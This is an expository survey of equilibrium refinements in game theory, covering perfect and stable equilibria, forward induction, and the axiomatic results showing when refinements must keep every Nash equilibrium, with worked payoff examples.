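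In infinite games, perfection can also treat strategies with identical payoffs differently. Suppose player 1 chooses Up, which earns 0, or Down, which earns 1. Player 2 chooses a positive whole number or ∞. Both 1 and ∞ always earn her 0, while any other number n earns 1/n against Up and −1/n² against Down. If player 1 chooses Up by mistake with probability ε, then n earns ε/n − (1 − ε)/n², which is largest when n is about 2(1 − ε)/ε, or 198 for ε = 0.01. The best number grows without limit as mistakes become rarer, so (Down, ∞) is the only perfect equilibrium, even though 1 has the same payoffs as ∞.

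### Finitely additive strategies

Some games have no equilibrium because the players want to choose ever larger numbers. Suppose two players each name a positive whole number. The player who names the higher number n gets 1/n and the other gets 0, and both get 0 if they tie. Whatever mixed strategies they use, one player's lowest number is no higher than the other's. That number never wins, but a higher one sometimes would, so that player would do better not to use it. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium in ordinary mixed strategies.

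Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. If we require this only for finitely many events, a player can use a diffuse strategy, which gives each individual number probability zero and all the numbers together probability one. Any number the opponent names is then almost certain to lose. The equilibria of this game are then exactly the pairs of diffuse strategies, all of them are perfect, and both players get 0. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* proves that perfect equilibria exist for arbitrary action sets, provided that step-like functions can approximate the payoffs uniformly.

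The drawback is that nobody can describe such a strategy explicitly. Greinecker and colleagues point out that proving these strictly finitely additive probabilities exist requires a strong form of the axiom of choice. Allowing them can also change the solution completely. In any perfect equilibrium of the Up/Down game, player 2 then uses only certain diffuse strategies and never 1 or ∞, although all diffuse strategies earn the same.

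### Potential games and networks

Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean prove with much less machinery that potential games have perfect equilibria, assuming that strategy sets are compact and the potential is upper semicontinuous, meaning that it may jump up at a point but not down. Allowing small mistakes replaces the potential with its average over those mistakes. The average is still upper semicontinuous, so it has a maximizer, which is a pure equilibrium of the perturbed game. As the mistakes vanish, these equilibria have a limit that maximizes the original potential and is perfect. Some of these games have no strictly perfect equilibrium, but those that have one are dense in the class.

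They also show what happens without upper semicontinuity. Player 1 chooses 1 or one of the fractions 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, and player 2 chooses a number between 0 and 1. Both get the same payoff:

| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 chooses a fraction f | f | 1/2 |

The only equilibrium is (1, 0), and it maximizes the potential. But if player 2 mistakenly plays something other than 0 with probability 0.02, choosing 1 earns player 1 0.98. Choosing a fraction f earns 0.98f + 0.01, which approaches 0.99 as f approaches 1. Player 1 can always do better with a fraction closer to 1, so the perturbed game has no equilibrium. The same happens however rare the mistakes are, so the game has no perfect equilibrium.

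Resource constraints can also leave a refinement with no solution. *Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games* (Fixary, Castera and Laraki, 2026) studies agents who choose how much effort to put into their links with one another. A network is coalitionwise stable if no agent wants to weaken one of her links and no group can strengthen its link, within its members' budgets, and make them all better off. Suppose that agent 1 has one unit of time to divide between a link with agent 2, which both want to strengthen, and a link with agent 3, which both want to avoid. The only coalitionwise stable network puts all of agent 1's time into the first link. If the second link gets even a little weight by mistake, that plan exceeds agent 1's budget.

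Even without the requirement that the plan stay affordable, a solution may not exist. Suppose that agents 1, 2 and 3 all want more of every link they belong to, and a mistake leaves a little of agent 1's time unused. Agent 1's links with agents 2 and 3 should then each expand to use that time, but together they would exceed the budget. Fixary and colleagues therefore check each link against the budget left over in the original network, without the mistakes. Trembling-hand equilibria defined this way exist if payoffs are continuous and each agent's payoff from a link moves in only one direction as the link strengthens.

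Without that last condition, existence can fail even with unlimited budgets. Let x be the weight of the link between agents 1 and 2, and y the weight of the link between agents 1 and 3. Agents 1 and 2 each get x − x² − xy/2, and agent 3 gets −y/2. The only coalitionwise stable network has x = 1/2 and y = 0. If y is slightly positive by mistake, the best x is 1/2 − y/4, so 1/2 is never optimal and no trembling-hand equilibrium exists. An alternative definition takes limits of stable networks in slightly restricted games, following Selten's 1975 approach. It selects x = 1/2, because 1/2 − y/4 converges to 1/2 as y goes to 0. The two definitions agree in finite games because a player's expected payoff is linear in her own mixed strategy, but here the payoff is curved in x, so the best x changes with any mistake in y.

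## Why do some refinements select sets of equilibria instead of single ones?

The L/M/R game has no equilibrium that survives every small mistake, although all its equilibria lead to the same outcome. *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (Kohlberg and Mertens, 1986) gives a more general reason for accepting a set of equilibria as a solution. It lists properties that a self-enforcing solution should have, and no rule that selects single equilibria can satisfy all of them.

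- **Existence.** Every finite game has a solution.
- **Undominated strategies.** Solutions never use weakly dominated strategies.
- **Backward induction.** If the game comes from a tree, each solution contains a sequential equilibrium of that tree.
- **Invariance.** Solutions depend only on the reduced normal form, which is the payoff table without any pure strategy that duplicates another strategy or a mixture of others.
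- **Deletion of irrelevant strategies.** If we delete a weakly dominated strategy, or one that is not a best response to any equilibrium in the solution, the solution still contains a solution of the smaller game.

The case for invariance is that a player who can choose Top or Middle can also toss a coin between them, so listing the coin toss as a separate strategy gives her no new options. Invariance also implies that it doesn't matter whether player 1 chooses among Out, Middle and Bottom in one step or two, a change that did affect sequential equilibrium.

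### Why a single equilibrium is not enough

One conflict is between undominated strategies and deletion. Hillas and Kohlberg illustrate it with an example from the 1986 paper:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| M | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

T strictly dominates M and B, so player 1 chooses T, and player 2 gets 2 from either L or R. If we delete M, L weakly dominates R and the solution must be (T, L). If we delete B instead, R weakly dominates L and the solution must be (T, R). Only a set of equilibria can include both.

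Backward induction and invariance also conflict. Suppose that player 1 can take a payoff of 1 or go in and play a matching game for higher stakes:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| In and Heads | 2, −2 | −2, 2 |
| In and Tails | −2, 2 | 2, −2 |

After player 1 goes in, the only equilibrium is for both players to mix equally, so player 2 plans Heads with probability 1/2. Player 1 would expect 0 from going in, so she takes the 1.

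Suppose player 1 also has a third option after going in, a lottery that gives the result of Out or of "In and Heads" with equal probability. The lottery is a mixture of strategies she already has, so by invariance adding it should not matter. It earns her 3/2 against Heads and −1/2 against Tails. If player 2 chooses Heads with probability q, "In and Tails" earns 2 − 4q and the lottery earns 2q − 1/2. Player 2 keeps player 1's payoff as low as possible by making these equal, at q = 5/12. Player 1 would then expect 1/3 from going in, so she still stays out and gets 1, but player 2 now chooses Heads with a different probability.

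Other lotteries between Out and "In and Heads" give every q between 1/4 and 1/2, and lotteries between Out and "In and Tails" give every q between 1/2 and 3/4. These are the plans against which Out is optimal, so the solution must include essentially all of them. Hillas and Kohlberg find this reasonable, because player 1 doesn't need a precise expectation of player 2's choice to see that she should stay out.

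A solution may even need to include plans that backward induction rejects. Van Damme shows this with a game in which players take turns choosing whether to take a pot of money or leave it. The pot starts at one dollar and doubles each time a player leaves it. If nobody has taken it after three turns, each player gets three dollars.

| | Take | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Take at once | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Leave, then take | 0, 2 | 4, 0 |
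| Leave, then leave | 0, 2 | 3, 3 |

By backward induction, player 1 takes the dollar at once and player 2 plans to take the money if she gets a turn. If that were the whole solution, player 1's strategy "leave, then take" would earn him 0 instead of 1, so we could delete it. After that deletion, Leave weakly dominates Take for player 2, and the players end up with 3 each, contradicting the original solution. The solution must therefore also include the equilibrium in which player 2 leaves the money with probability 1/4, because "leave, then take" then earns 1 as well and can't be deleted.

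### Kohlberg-Mertens stable sets

Kohlberg and Mertens define stability using Selten's perturbed games. A closed set of equilibria is Kohlberg-Mertens stable if every perturbed game with sufficiently rare mistakes has an equilibrium close to the set, and no closed proper subset of it has this property.

In the T/M/B game, player 2 prefers R if M is the more likely mistake and L if B is. A set that survives all mistakes must therefore contain both (T, L) and (T, R). These two equilibria are enough, because both survive when the mistakes are equally likely. The stable set consists of these two points, so it isn't connected.

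Kohlberg and Mertens also considered requiring robustness to every small change in the payoffs, but rejected this because it can force a solution to include weakly dominated strategies. In Van Damme's example, a dollar game where both players get 5 if player 2 takes the money, player 1 leaves the money and player 2 takes it. For player 1, planning to take the money at the third turn weakly dominates planning to leave it there, since the plans differ only if player 2 leaves the money. A tiny bonus for planning to leave the money at the third turn makes that plan the only optimal one, so a set robust to every small payoff change has to contain it.

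### The structure theorem and existence

Every finite game has a Kohlberg-Mertens stable set. The proof relies on their structure theorem, which describes the equilibria of all games of a given size together. With the players and their strategies fixed, a game is a list of payoffs, or a point in a Euclidean space. The graph of equilibria is the set of pairs (u, s) in which s is an equilibrium of the game u. According to the theorem, this graph is a deformed copy of the space of games, meaning that some one-to-one map between the two is continuous in both directions.

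To construct the map, split each player's payoffs from a strategy a into their average over the others' pure strategies and the deviations from that average. Keep the deviations, but replace the average with

z_i(a) = s_i(a) + u_i(a, s),

the probability of a plus its payoff in equilibrium. The result is again a list of the same length, so it is a point in the space of games.

We can recover the equilibrium from this list. A strategy in use earns the equilibrium payoff w_i, so z_i(a) exceeds w_i by the strategy's probability. An unused strategy earns at most w_i, so its z_i(a) doesn't exceed w_i. Only one number w_i makes the excesses add up to 1, and those excesses are the probabilities. In the Top/Bottom game, for instance, player 1 uses each strategy with probability 1/2 and earns 2/3 from it, so both values of z are 7/6, and only w = 2/3 makes the excesses add up to 1. Subtracting the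 probabilities from z gives the payoffs, and from those we can work out the original averages.

The rest of the existence proof is topological.

1. Project each pair (u, s) to its game u. If we hold the deviations fixed, this moves points of the copy by a bounded distance, so we can gradually deform the projection into the identity map. The graph lies over the space of games like a sheet that may have folds. If we hold its edges in place, no amount of pulling will uncover a spot.
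2. Take a game and a small ball of games around it. The game has finitely many components of equilibria, so the part of the sheet above the ball splits into separate pieces, one near each component.
3. Suppose that every piece misses some game in the ball. We could then push each piece away from the game it misses, out to the edge of the ball, without moving the parts already above the edge. This would uncover the inside of the ball, which is impossible. So for at least one component, every nearby game has an equilibrium close to it.
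4. Since small mistakes act like small payoff changes, this component survives all of them. By compactness, it contains a smallest closed set that also does.

### A stable set without a sequential equilibrium

Kohlberg and Mertens knew their definition was unsatisfactory, because stable sets need not be connected or satisfy backward induction. They included an example by Faruk Gul, which van Damme works through. In it, player 3 can stay out, which gives the three players payoffs of 0, 0 and 2, or enter, in which case all three simultaneously choose a or b.

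| Players 1 and 2 who match player 3 | Players 1 and 2 get | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 each | 0 |
| One | 1 each | 5 |
| Neither | 0 each | 1 |

In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, player 3 enters and everyone mixes equally between a and b. Player 3 expects 0/4 + 5/2 + 1/4 = 2.75, which is more than 2.

Suppose that player 3 intends to stay out but sometimes enters by mistake, and then chooses a with probability α. If players 1 and 2 both choose a, each gets 3α, and a player who switches to b gets 1. So (a, a) is a strict equilibrium between them if α > 1/3, and (b, b) is one if α < 2/3. Every α satisfies at least one of these conditions. When players 1 and 2 make the same choice, player 3 can get at most 1 by entering, so staying out is optimal. The two equilibria in which player 3 stays out and the others choose (a, a) or (b, b) therefore form a Kohlberg-Mertens stable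 set. Neither equilibrium is subgame perfect, so neither is sequential.

Mertens repaired the definition in a series of papers that began in 1989. We can see the idea by plotting the equilibria of the perturbed games above a line representing α. The equilibrium in which everyone mixes traces a curve from α = 0 to α = 1. The equilibria around (a, a) form a curve that starts above α = 1, turns back near α = 1/3 and returns to α = 1. The curve around (b, b) is its mirror image, with both ends above α = 0. Together these two curves cover the whole line, which is all that the 1986 definition requires. But we could pull each one back to its own end of the line like a loop of string, leaving the middle uncovered. We can't do this with the curve from the mixed equilibrium, because it joins the two ends of the line.

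A Mertens-stable set is the limit, as mistakes vanish, of a connected piece of the equilibrium graph that covers the space of mistakes and still covers all of it after any deformation that leaves the part above the edge of the space in place. The exact definition uses cohomology, an algebraic way of counting how often the piece covers the space, because adding duplicate strategies can change which sets meet the simple deformation condition.

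Govindan and Wilson explain why this restores backward induction. If a piece covers the mistakes in Mertens's sense, then under any continuous rule that assigns mistakes to the equilibria in it, some equilibrium is assigned exactly the mistakes of the game it came from. We can choose a rule that makes worse mistakes far rarer, and play at that equilibrium is then ε-proper. Every Mertens-stable set therefore contains a proper equilibrium, and hence a sequential one. Mertens-stable sets are also connected, contain only perfect equilibria and meet the other 1986 requirements.

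### Forward induction

The requirement about deleting strategies captures forward induction. Players who use backward induction assume only that everyone will be rational in the future, while players who use forward induction also interpret past moves as part of a rational plan whenever possible.

The standard example is the earlier game in which player 1 can take a sure payoff of 2 or enter the battle of the sexes, a coordination game. The last row of the table is an extra strategy, which we can ignore for now.

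| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| In and X | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| In and Y | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Out with probability 3/4, otherwise In and X | 2.25, 0.25 | 1.5, 0 |

Staying out is subgame perfect, because (Y, Y) is an equilibrium after entry. But player 1 would give up a sure 2 only in the hope of getting 3, so player 2 should respond to entry with X, which makes entry worthwhile.

Stability leads to the same conclusion without relying on what player 2 infers. Suppose that player 1 chooses "In and X" by mistake ten times as often as "In and Y". Out strictly dominates "In and Y", so she chooses "In and Y" only by mistake. Player 2 therefore faces X at least ten times as often as Y. Matching X gives player 2 a payoff of 1 and matching Y gives 3, so player 2's best response is X. Player 1 then does better by choosing "In and X" than by staying out. This perturbed game has no equilibrium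 in which player 1 stays out, so no set of such equilibria is stable in either version. The strict equilibrium with payoffs (3, 1) survives all small mistakes and is the only stable set.

The conclusion holds even if entry could be a slip that gives player 2 no information about player 1's plans, because we can derive it from backward induction and invariance alone. The last row of the table is a mixture of strategies player 1 already has, so adding it should change nothing. Suppose that she can choose it after going in. It then strictly dominates "In and Y" within the subgame, since it earns 2.25 instead of 0 against X and 1.5 instead of 1 against Y. Player 2's best response to any of player 1's remaining strategies is X, and player 1's best response to X is "In and X". The only subgame perfect outcome is therefore (3, 1). To keep the outcome in which player 1 stays out, one has to give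 up either invariance or subgame perfection.

This reply assumes that the same player decides whether to enter and what to do afterwards. Van Damme points out that if separate agents made the two decisions, staying out would be sensible, because the first agent's choice couldn't reveal the second agent's plan.

Forward induction can also have implausibly strong effects. Suppose that there is no outside option, but player 1 can publicly destroy 1 unit of her own payoff before the battle of the sexes. Destroying it and then choosing Y would earn her at most 0, while she can guarantee 3/4 by destroying nothing and choosing X with probability 1/4. If she destroys the unit, player 2 should therefore expect X, which gives player 1 3 − 1 = 2. Destroying nothing and choosing Y earns her at most 1, so she should not do that either. Player 2 should then expect X even if she destroys nothing, and player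 1 gets her favourite equilibrium, with a payoff of 3, without destroying anything. Van Damme reports that this is the only stable outcome.

Van Damme also mentions an argument by Gul and David Pearce that forward induction loses much of its power if players can observe a public random signal. Srihari Govindan and Arthur Robson replied that the argument depends on weakly dominated strategies.

Others have wanted more forward induction than stability provides. Van Damme proposed that if only one equilibrium of the game after entry gives player 1 more than her outside option, she should enter and the players should then play that equilibrium. Stability doesn't guarantee this, as the following game shows.

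| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| In and U | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| In and D | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

After entry, player 1 gets 3 in the equilibrium (U, L) and 1.5 in the other two. Yet staying out is also a stable outcome, even in Mertens's version of stability. Hillas and Kohlberg defend this result by arguing that player 1 may be unsure whether player 2 will choose L or C. If she thinks L has probability 2/3, U is as good as staying out, and if she thinks L has probability 1/3, D is as good as staying out. Player 2 therefore can't tell from an unexpected entry whether player 1 intends to play U or D.

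### Deriving stability from axioms

Kohlberg and Mertens listed requirements and then looked for a definition that met them, which left open whether other definitions might do equally well. Govindan and Wilson (2012), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection for Generic Two‐Player Games*, answered this for two players with three axioms:

- **Undominated strategies.** Every equilibrium in a solution uses only undominated strategies.
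- **Backward induction.** Every solution contains a quasi-perfect equilibrium.
- **Immunity to presentation.** Suppose we embed the game in a larger one with more strategies and players, without affecting the original players' feasible mixed strategies or expected payoffs. The solutions of the larger game, restricted to the original one, are then the solutions of the original.

For generic tree payoffs, every solution that satisfies these axioms is a Mertens-stable set.

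In 2025, Govindan and Wilson extended the approach to any number of players. They kept the backward induction axiom, dropped the one on undominated strategies and used two invariance axioms:

- **Irrelevant strategies.** Adding weakly dominated strategies does not change the solutions if the Nash equilibria stay the same and the additions create no new considerations for the players. More precisely, for any play close to the original game, some profile of original strategies must lead every player to rank her original strategies in the same way.
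- **Irrelevant players.** The same is true of adding players whose choices don't matter to the original ones. An outsider may have a move that overrides an original player's choice, but no equilibrium may use it, and it must not create new considerations either.

The condition on rankings avoids the conflict in the first example of this section. Suppose player 1 has only T, so that player 2 gets 2 from both L and R. Adding M gives player 2 a reason to prefer R, so the axiom does not apply. The axiom would apply if the new strategy gave player 2 equal payoffs from L and R.

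Mertens's stable sets satisfy all three axioms. If another solution concept also satisfies them, then for generic tree payoffs each of its solutions contains a Mertens-stable set, so the concept can select only stable outcomes. The result is slightly stronger for two-player games, where the solutions themselves are stable sets. The two-player case is easier because every undominated equilibrium is perfect and the stable sets are the connected components of the perfect equilibria.

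The proof starts from a solution that contains no stable set. For such a solution, some continuous rule assigns each nearby equilibrium mistakes different from those that produced it. Govindan and Wilson build this rule into a larger game by adding outside players. One outsider's best response is to choose the mistakes that the rule assigns, and another's is to copy her. Added dominated strategies then link the original players' mistakes to the copied choice. The solution could contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium of the larger game only if the rule assigned some equilibrium the mistakes that produced it. Since the rule never does, the solution violates backward induction in the larger game.

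None of the axioms is redundant. Perfect equilibrium satisfies both invariance axioms but not backward induction. To show that the axiom on irrelevant players is needed, Govindan and Wilson describe a concept that selects the stable sets in every game except the battle of the sexes with an outside option and its extensions by irrelevant strategies, where it also allows player 1 to stay out. The concept satisfies the other two axioms because player 1 chooses among her three strategies in a single step in that game, which makes staying out quasi-perfect.

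Without the condition on rankings, the invariance axioms instead select the components whose index, a measure of robustness to payoff changes, is nonzero. These components can include weakly dominated strategies, so Govindan and Wilson prefer stability.

The theorems don't cover trees with ties. In one such tree, where players always know what has happened, backward induction gives both players 0, but the only stable set contains a continuum of outcomes. Govindan and Wilson think a somewhat weaker concept than Mertens's may turn out to be right for games of this kind.

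They also admit that checking stability in applications is "a forbidding task", since it requires constructing the graph of equilibria over all perturbed games and examining its topology. They suggest using the properties of stable sets to narrow down the candidates, or finding particular mistakes that a candidate doesn't survive. As van Damme notes, most economic applications eliminate every outcome but one and then rely on the existence theorem to conclude that the remaining outcome is stable. Govindan did this in 1995 for Kreps and Wilson's chain-store model, using only the general properties of Mertens-stable sets. The one stable outcome is the equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson had singled out as reasonable.

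## Can a refinement treat related games consistently and still remove equilibria?

Kohlberg and Mertens's requirements and Govindan and Wilson's axioms connect the solutions of different games, and sets of equilibria can satisfy them. Other papers impose similar requirements on rules that select individual profiles. In several of their theorems, the only non-empty rule that meets the requirements is the one that keeps every Nash equilibrium.

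### When some players commit

Suppose that three players settle on a profile and one of them then commits to her part of it. The other two face a smaller game, in which her strategy is a fixed feature of the payoffs. This is their reduced game. Peleg and Tijs (1996), in *The Consistency Principle for Games in Strategic Form*, built an account of Nash equilibrium on the idea that the remaining players should have no reason to revise their plans. Three axioms matter here:

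- **Reduced-game consistency.** If s is a solution of a game, then any group's part of s is a solution of the game that remains when everyone else commits to s.
- **One-person rationality.** In a game with one player, every solution maximizes her payoff.
- **Non-emptiness.** Every game in the class has a solution.

Reduced-game consistency and one-person rationality together imply that every solution is a Nash equilibrium. If everyone except player i commits to a solution s, then by consistency s_i is a solution of the one-player game that remains. By one-person rationality, no other strategy earns player i more against the others' strategies. The same is true of every player.

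This still allows a rule to drop some equilibria. Peleg and Tijs prevented that with a further axiom, converse consistency, which requires a rule to select any profile that is a solution in all of its reduced games. A defender of refinements could reject that axiom because it nearly assumes the conclusion. But Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*, showed that non-emptiness has the same effect. For finite games with mixed strategies, and for games with compact convex strategy sets and continuous concave payoffs, no rule can satisfy the three axioms above and remove an equilibrium.

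The proof starts with an equilibrium of a game and adds players to form a larger game, called an ancestor. The ancestor has only one equilibrium, in which the original players play the equilibrium we started with. When the extra players commit to their strategies in that equilibrium, the original game remains. A non-empty rule must select the ancestor's only equilibrium, so by consistency it must also select the original one.

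Take the equilibrium of the entry game in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent would fight with probability 3/4. To build a simple ancestor of this game, add an outsider who chooses Bonus or Penalty. If the incumbent plans to fight, Bonus raises its payoff by 2 and Penalty lowers it by 2. The outsider gets 0 from Penalty. Bonus gives the outsider 3 if the incumbent plans to acquiesce and −1 if it plans to fight, for an average of 3 − 4q if the incumbent fights with probability q.

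- If q < 3/4, the outsider chooses Bonus. Planning to fight then earns the incumbent at least 1 more than acquiescing, so q would have to be 1.
- If q > 3/4, the outsider chooses Penalty, and the incumbent prefers to acquiesce, so q would have to be 0.
- So q = 3/4. Entering earns the entrant 3/4, less than the 1 it gets from staying out. With no entry, the incumbent is willing to mix only if Bonus and Penalty are equally likely.

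This is the larger game's only equilibrium. If the outsider commits to choosing each option half the time, Bonus and Penalty cancel out and the two firms are again playing the entry game. Any rule that satisfies the three axioms must therefore keep this equilibrium, in which the entrant stays out for fear of a fight. With other payoffs for the outsider, the argument covers every q strictly between 2/3 and 1.

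Peleg and Sudhölter (1997), in *An Axiomatization of Nash Equilibria in Economic Situations*, give a general construction for games with continuous payoffs that are quasi-concave in each player's own strategy. They add a shadow player for each original player, whose only aim is to copy her. The original player pays a penalty equal to the distance between her strategy and the target equilibrium, multiplied by her shadow's distance from it. In equilibrium the shadow copies her exactly, so she can avoid the penalty only by playing the target. If the shadows commit to the target, the penalty disappears, leaving the original payoffs.

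Perfect equilibrium violates reduced-game consistency. In the larger game, the equilibrium survives small mistakes because the outsider can adjust. If the entrant enters by mistake with probability ε, the outsider can choose Bonus with probability 1/2 + ε/4, which exactly compensates the incumbent for the risk of having to fight. In the reduced game, the outsider is committed to even odds, so the incumbent strictly prefers to acquiesce. Reduced-game consistency treats a player who has a reason to choose a strategy the same as one who must play it. Govindan and Wilson's axiom on irrelevant players avoids this problem because it doesn't apply to an outsider whose choice affects the others' payoffs.

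### Averaging games

Brandl and Brandt keep the players fixed and compare games with different payoffs. Their three axioms are averaging consistency, consequentialism (the irrelevance of duplicate strategies), and the weak rationality axiom about strategies that are always strictly better.

Averaging consistency is motivated by the case where a coin toss decides which of two games the players are in. If they would play the same profile in either game, they should also play it when they have to choose before the toss. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (Brandl, 2026) describes this as an application of Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, that someone who would make the same choice whether or not an event occurs should also make it without knowing whether it occurs.

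The proof first shows that a rule satisfying these axioms selects only Nash equilibria. Suppose a rule selected (enter, fight) in the entry game, where the entrant gets 0 but could get 1 by staying out.

1. Give the incumbent three extra copies of Fight and leave them unused. By consequentialism, the rule still selects (enter, fight).
2. Relabel the three copies and Acquiesce in every possible way. The incumbent uses none of these four strategies, so the rule selects the same profile each time. By averaging consistency, it also selects the profile in the average of all these games. There, each of the four strategies has the payoffs of fighting with probability 3/4 and acquiescing with probability 1/4.
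3. Delete three of the four, since they are now duplicates. Entering earns the entrant 0 against Fight and 3/4 against the remaining mixture, while staying out earns 1 against both. Staying out is now strictly better whatever the incumbent does, yet it has probability 0, which violates the rationality axiom.

The general argument uses the same method twice. It first turns each player's mixed strategy into a single new strategy played with probability close to 1, then blends the other players' strategies with these new ones until the profitable deviation is better whatever the other players do. The axioms don't refer to expected payoffs, but copying and averaging force the rule to treat a mixture as equivalent to a strategy with the average payoffs.

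The other half of the proof shows that a non-empty rule must select every equilibrium. The first half implies that the rule must select the equilibrium of any game that has only one. Brandl and Brandt prove that, ignoring duplicates, any game with an equilibrium p is an average of games in which p is the only equilibrium. Averaging consistency then requires the rule to select p.

In the entry game, we can again take the equilibrium in which the incumbent would fight with probability 3/4. Split staying out into two copies and change the payoffs as follows:

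| | Fight | Acquiesce |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out, copy 1 | 0, 4 | 4, 3 |
| Stay out, copy 2 | 2, 2 | −2, 3 |
| Enter | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Entering is never a best response. If the incumbent fights with probability q, copy 1 earns 4(1 − q) and entering earns 3(1 − q), so copy 1 is better unless q = 1, when copy 2 earns 2 and entering earns 0. The incumbent prefers to fight if copy 1 is more likely than copy 2, and to acquiesce if copy 2 is more likely. The entrant prefers copy 1 if q < 3/4 and copy 2 if q > 3/4. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the entrant uses each copy half the time and the incumbent fights with probability 3/4.

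Swapping the payoffs of the two copies gives a new game with the same single equilibrium. The average of the two games has payoffs (1, 3) in all four stay-out cells, so it is the entry game with a duplicate strategy. Any non-empty rule that satisfies the axioms must therefore keep the equilibrium. The general proof is much harder because it requires such a decomposition for every equilibrium of every game. It relies on an extension of the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, which shows that certain matrices are averages of matrices containing only zeros and ones.

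### Which axiom each refinement violates

Perfect equilibrium is non-empty and satisfies consequentialism, so it must violate averaging consistency. Brandl and Brandt give an example in which the column player always gets 0. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, Top | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Game A, Bottom | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Game B, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game B, Bottom | 0 | 2 | 2 |
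| Average, Top | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average, Bottom | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The profile (Bottom, Column 3) is perfect in both Game A and Game B. In Game A, Bottom is a best response if the column player slips to Column 1 at least twice as often as to Column 2. In Game B, it is a best response if the column player slips to Column 2 at least twice as often as to Column 1. In the average game, Top weakly dominates Bottom, so the profile isn't perfect.

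Quasi-strict equilibrium, which requires players to use all their pure best responses, satisfies averaging consistency, because a player who uses exactly her best responses in each of two games also does so in their average. But it violates consequentialism, because a player who uses a strategy must also use any duplicate of it. In Brandl and Brandt's simplest case, a game with constant payoffs, only completely mixed profiles are quasi-strict, but consequentialism would require the rule to select every profile.

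| | Reduced-game consistency | Averaging consistency | Consequentialism | Non-empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quasi-strict | Yes | Yes | No | For two players only |
| Strict | Yes | Yes | No | No |

This violation of consequentialism seems minor, but quasi-strictness also removes little of interest. In the entry game it removes only the two endpoints of the segment of equilibria, so the threat to fight remains.

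Averaging consistency is also incompatible with strong equilibrium, which requires that no group of players can deviate together and all gain. Suppose (Bottom, Right) gives two players 1 each, and (Top, Left) gives 4 to one of them and 0 to the other. Moving jointly to (Top, Left) would hurt one player, so (Bottom, Right) is a strong equilibrium. It remains one if the two players' payoffs at (Top, Left) are swapped. In the average of these two games, (Top, Left) gives each player 2, so both gain by moving there and (Bottom, Right) is no longer a strong equilibrium.

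Brandl and Brandt point out that we can make any rule satisfy consequentialism and averaging consistency by adding a profile wherever either condition fails and repeating until neither does. If we start with a non-empty refinement of Nash equilibrium, this process always ends with the full set of Nash equilibria.

They also prove a version of their theorem for rules that satisfy the axioms only approximately. If relabelling a player's strategies only relabels the solutions, such rules select only approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. This extends only the first half of the theorem, so it doesn't settle how much a rule could remove if it violated the axioms slightly.

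### Removing and merging strategies

Michele Crescenzi's *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* uses neither extra players nor averages. The axioms concern what happens when strategies are removed from a game or when two smaller games are combined:

- **Joint dominance.** If each player has a strategy that is optimal whatever the others do, the profile of those strategies is a solution.
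- **Invariance to strictly dominated strategies.** Deleting strictly dominated strategies leaves the solutions unchanged.
- **Independence of irrelevant strategies.** A solution remains a solution if we delete strategies that it doesn't use.
- **Merging consistency.** Suppose that two smaller games each contain some of the strategies of a larger one and between them contain all of each player's strategies. A profile that is a solution of both smaller games is a solution of the larger one.

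The Nash equilibrium rule is the only one that satisfies all four, even among rules that may select nothing in some games. To see why, suppose a rule selected a profile s from which player j could gain by switching to t. If we delete every strategy except t and those in s, then s is still a solution by independence of irrelevant strategies. But in this smaller game t strictly dominates j's strategy in s, so deleting that strategy should leave the solutions unchanged. That is impossible, because s is no longer available.

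The equilibrium (stay out, fight) in the entry game illustrates the other direction. If the incumbent can only fight, the entrant gets 1 from staying out and 0 from entering, so joint dominance makes (stay out, fight) a solution. If the entrant can only stay out, the incumbent gets 3 from either plan, so joint dominance again makes it a solution. Merging these two smaller games gives the entry game, so merging consistency makes (stay out, fight) a solution there too. The same steps work for any equilibrium, with one player added at a time.

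So any strict refinement must violate joint dominance or merging consistency. Perfect equilibrium satisfies joint dominance, since a strategy that is always optimal is optimal against any mistakes. It must therefore violate merging consistency, and there is a good reason for this in the entry game. Whether the threat to fight is credible depends on what happens after entry, but the cell (enter, acquiesce) is in neither of the small games, and the incumbent never faces entry in the game where it has a choice. Merging consistency requires us to ignore the consideration that led Selten to propose refinements.

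The theorem applies to classes of games in which restricting a player to one or two strategies always gives another game in the class. Finite games with pure strategies form such a class, but finite games in which players can choose any mixed strategy do not, because a player restricted to two mixed strategies can no longer mix them. Crescenzi therefore has to include these restricted games for the axioms to yield the mixed equilibria as well.

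### What a defender of perfect equilibrium gives up

Averaging consistency is the hardest of these axioms to dismiss because it resembles the sure-thing principle, a principle of individual rationality. But the sure-thing principle concerns one person with one set of beliefs. In the example with Games A and B, Bottom is optimal in Game A only if the row player thinks Column 1 is at least twice as likely a mistake as Column 2, and in Game B only if she thinks Column 2 is at least twice as likely as Column 1. No single belief about mistakes makes Bottom optimal in both games, so a player who rejects Bottom in the average game is not inconsistent.

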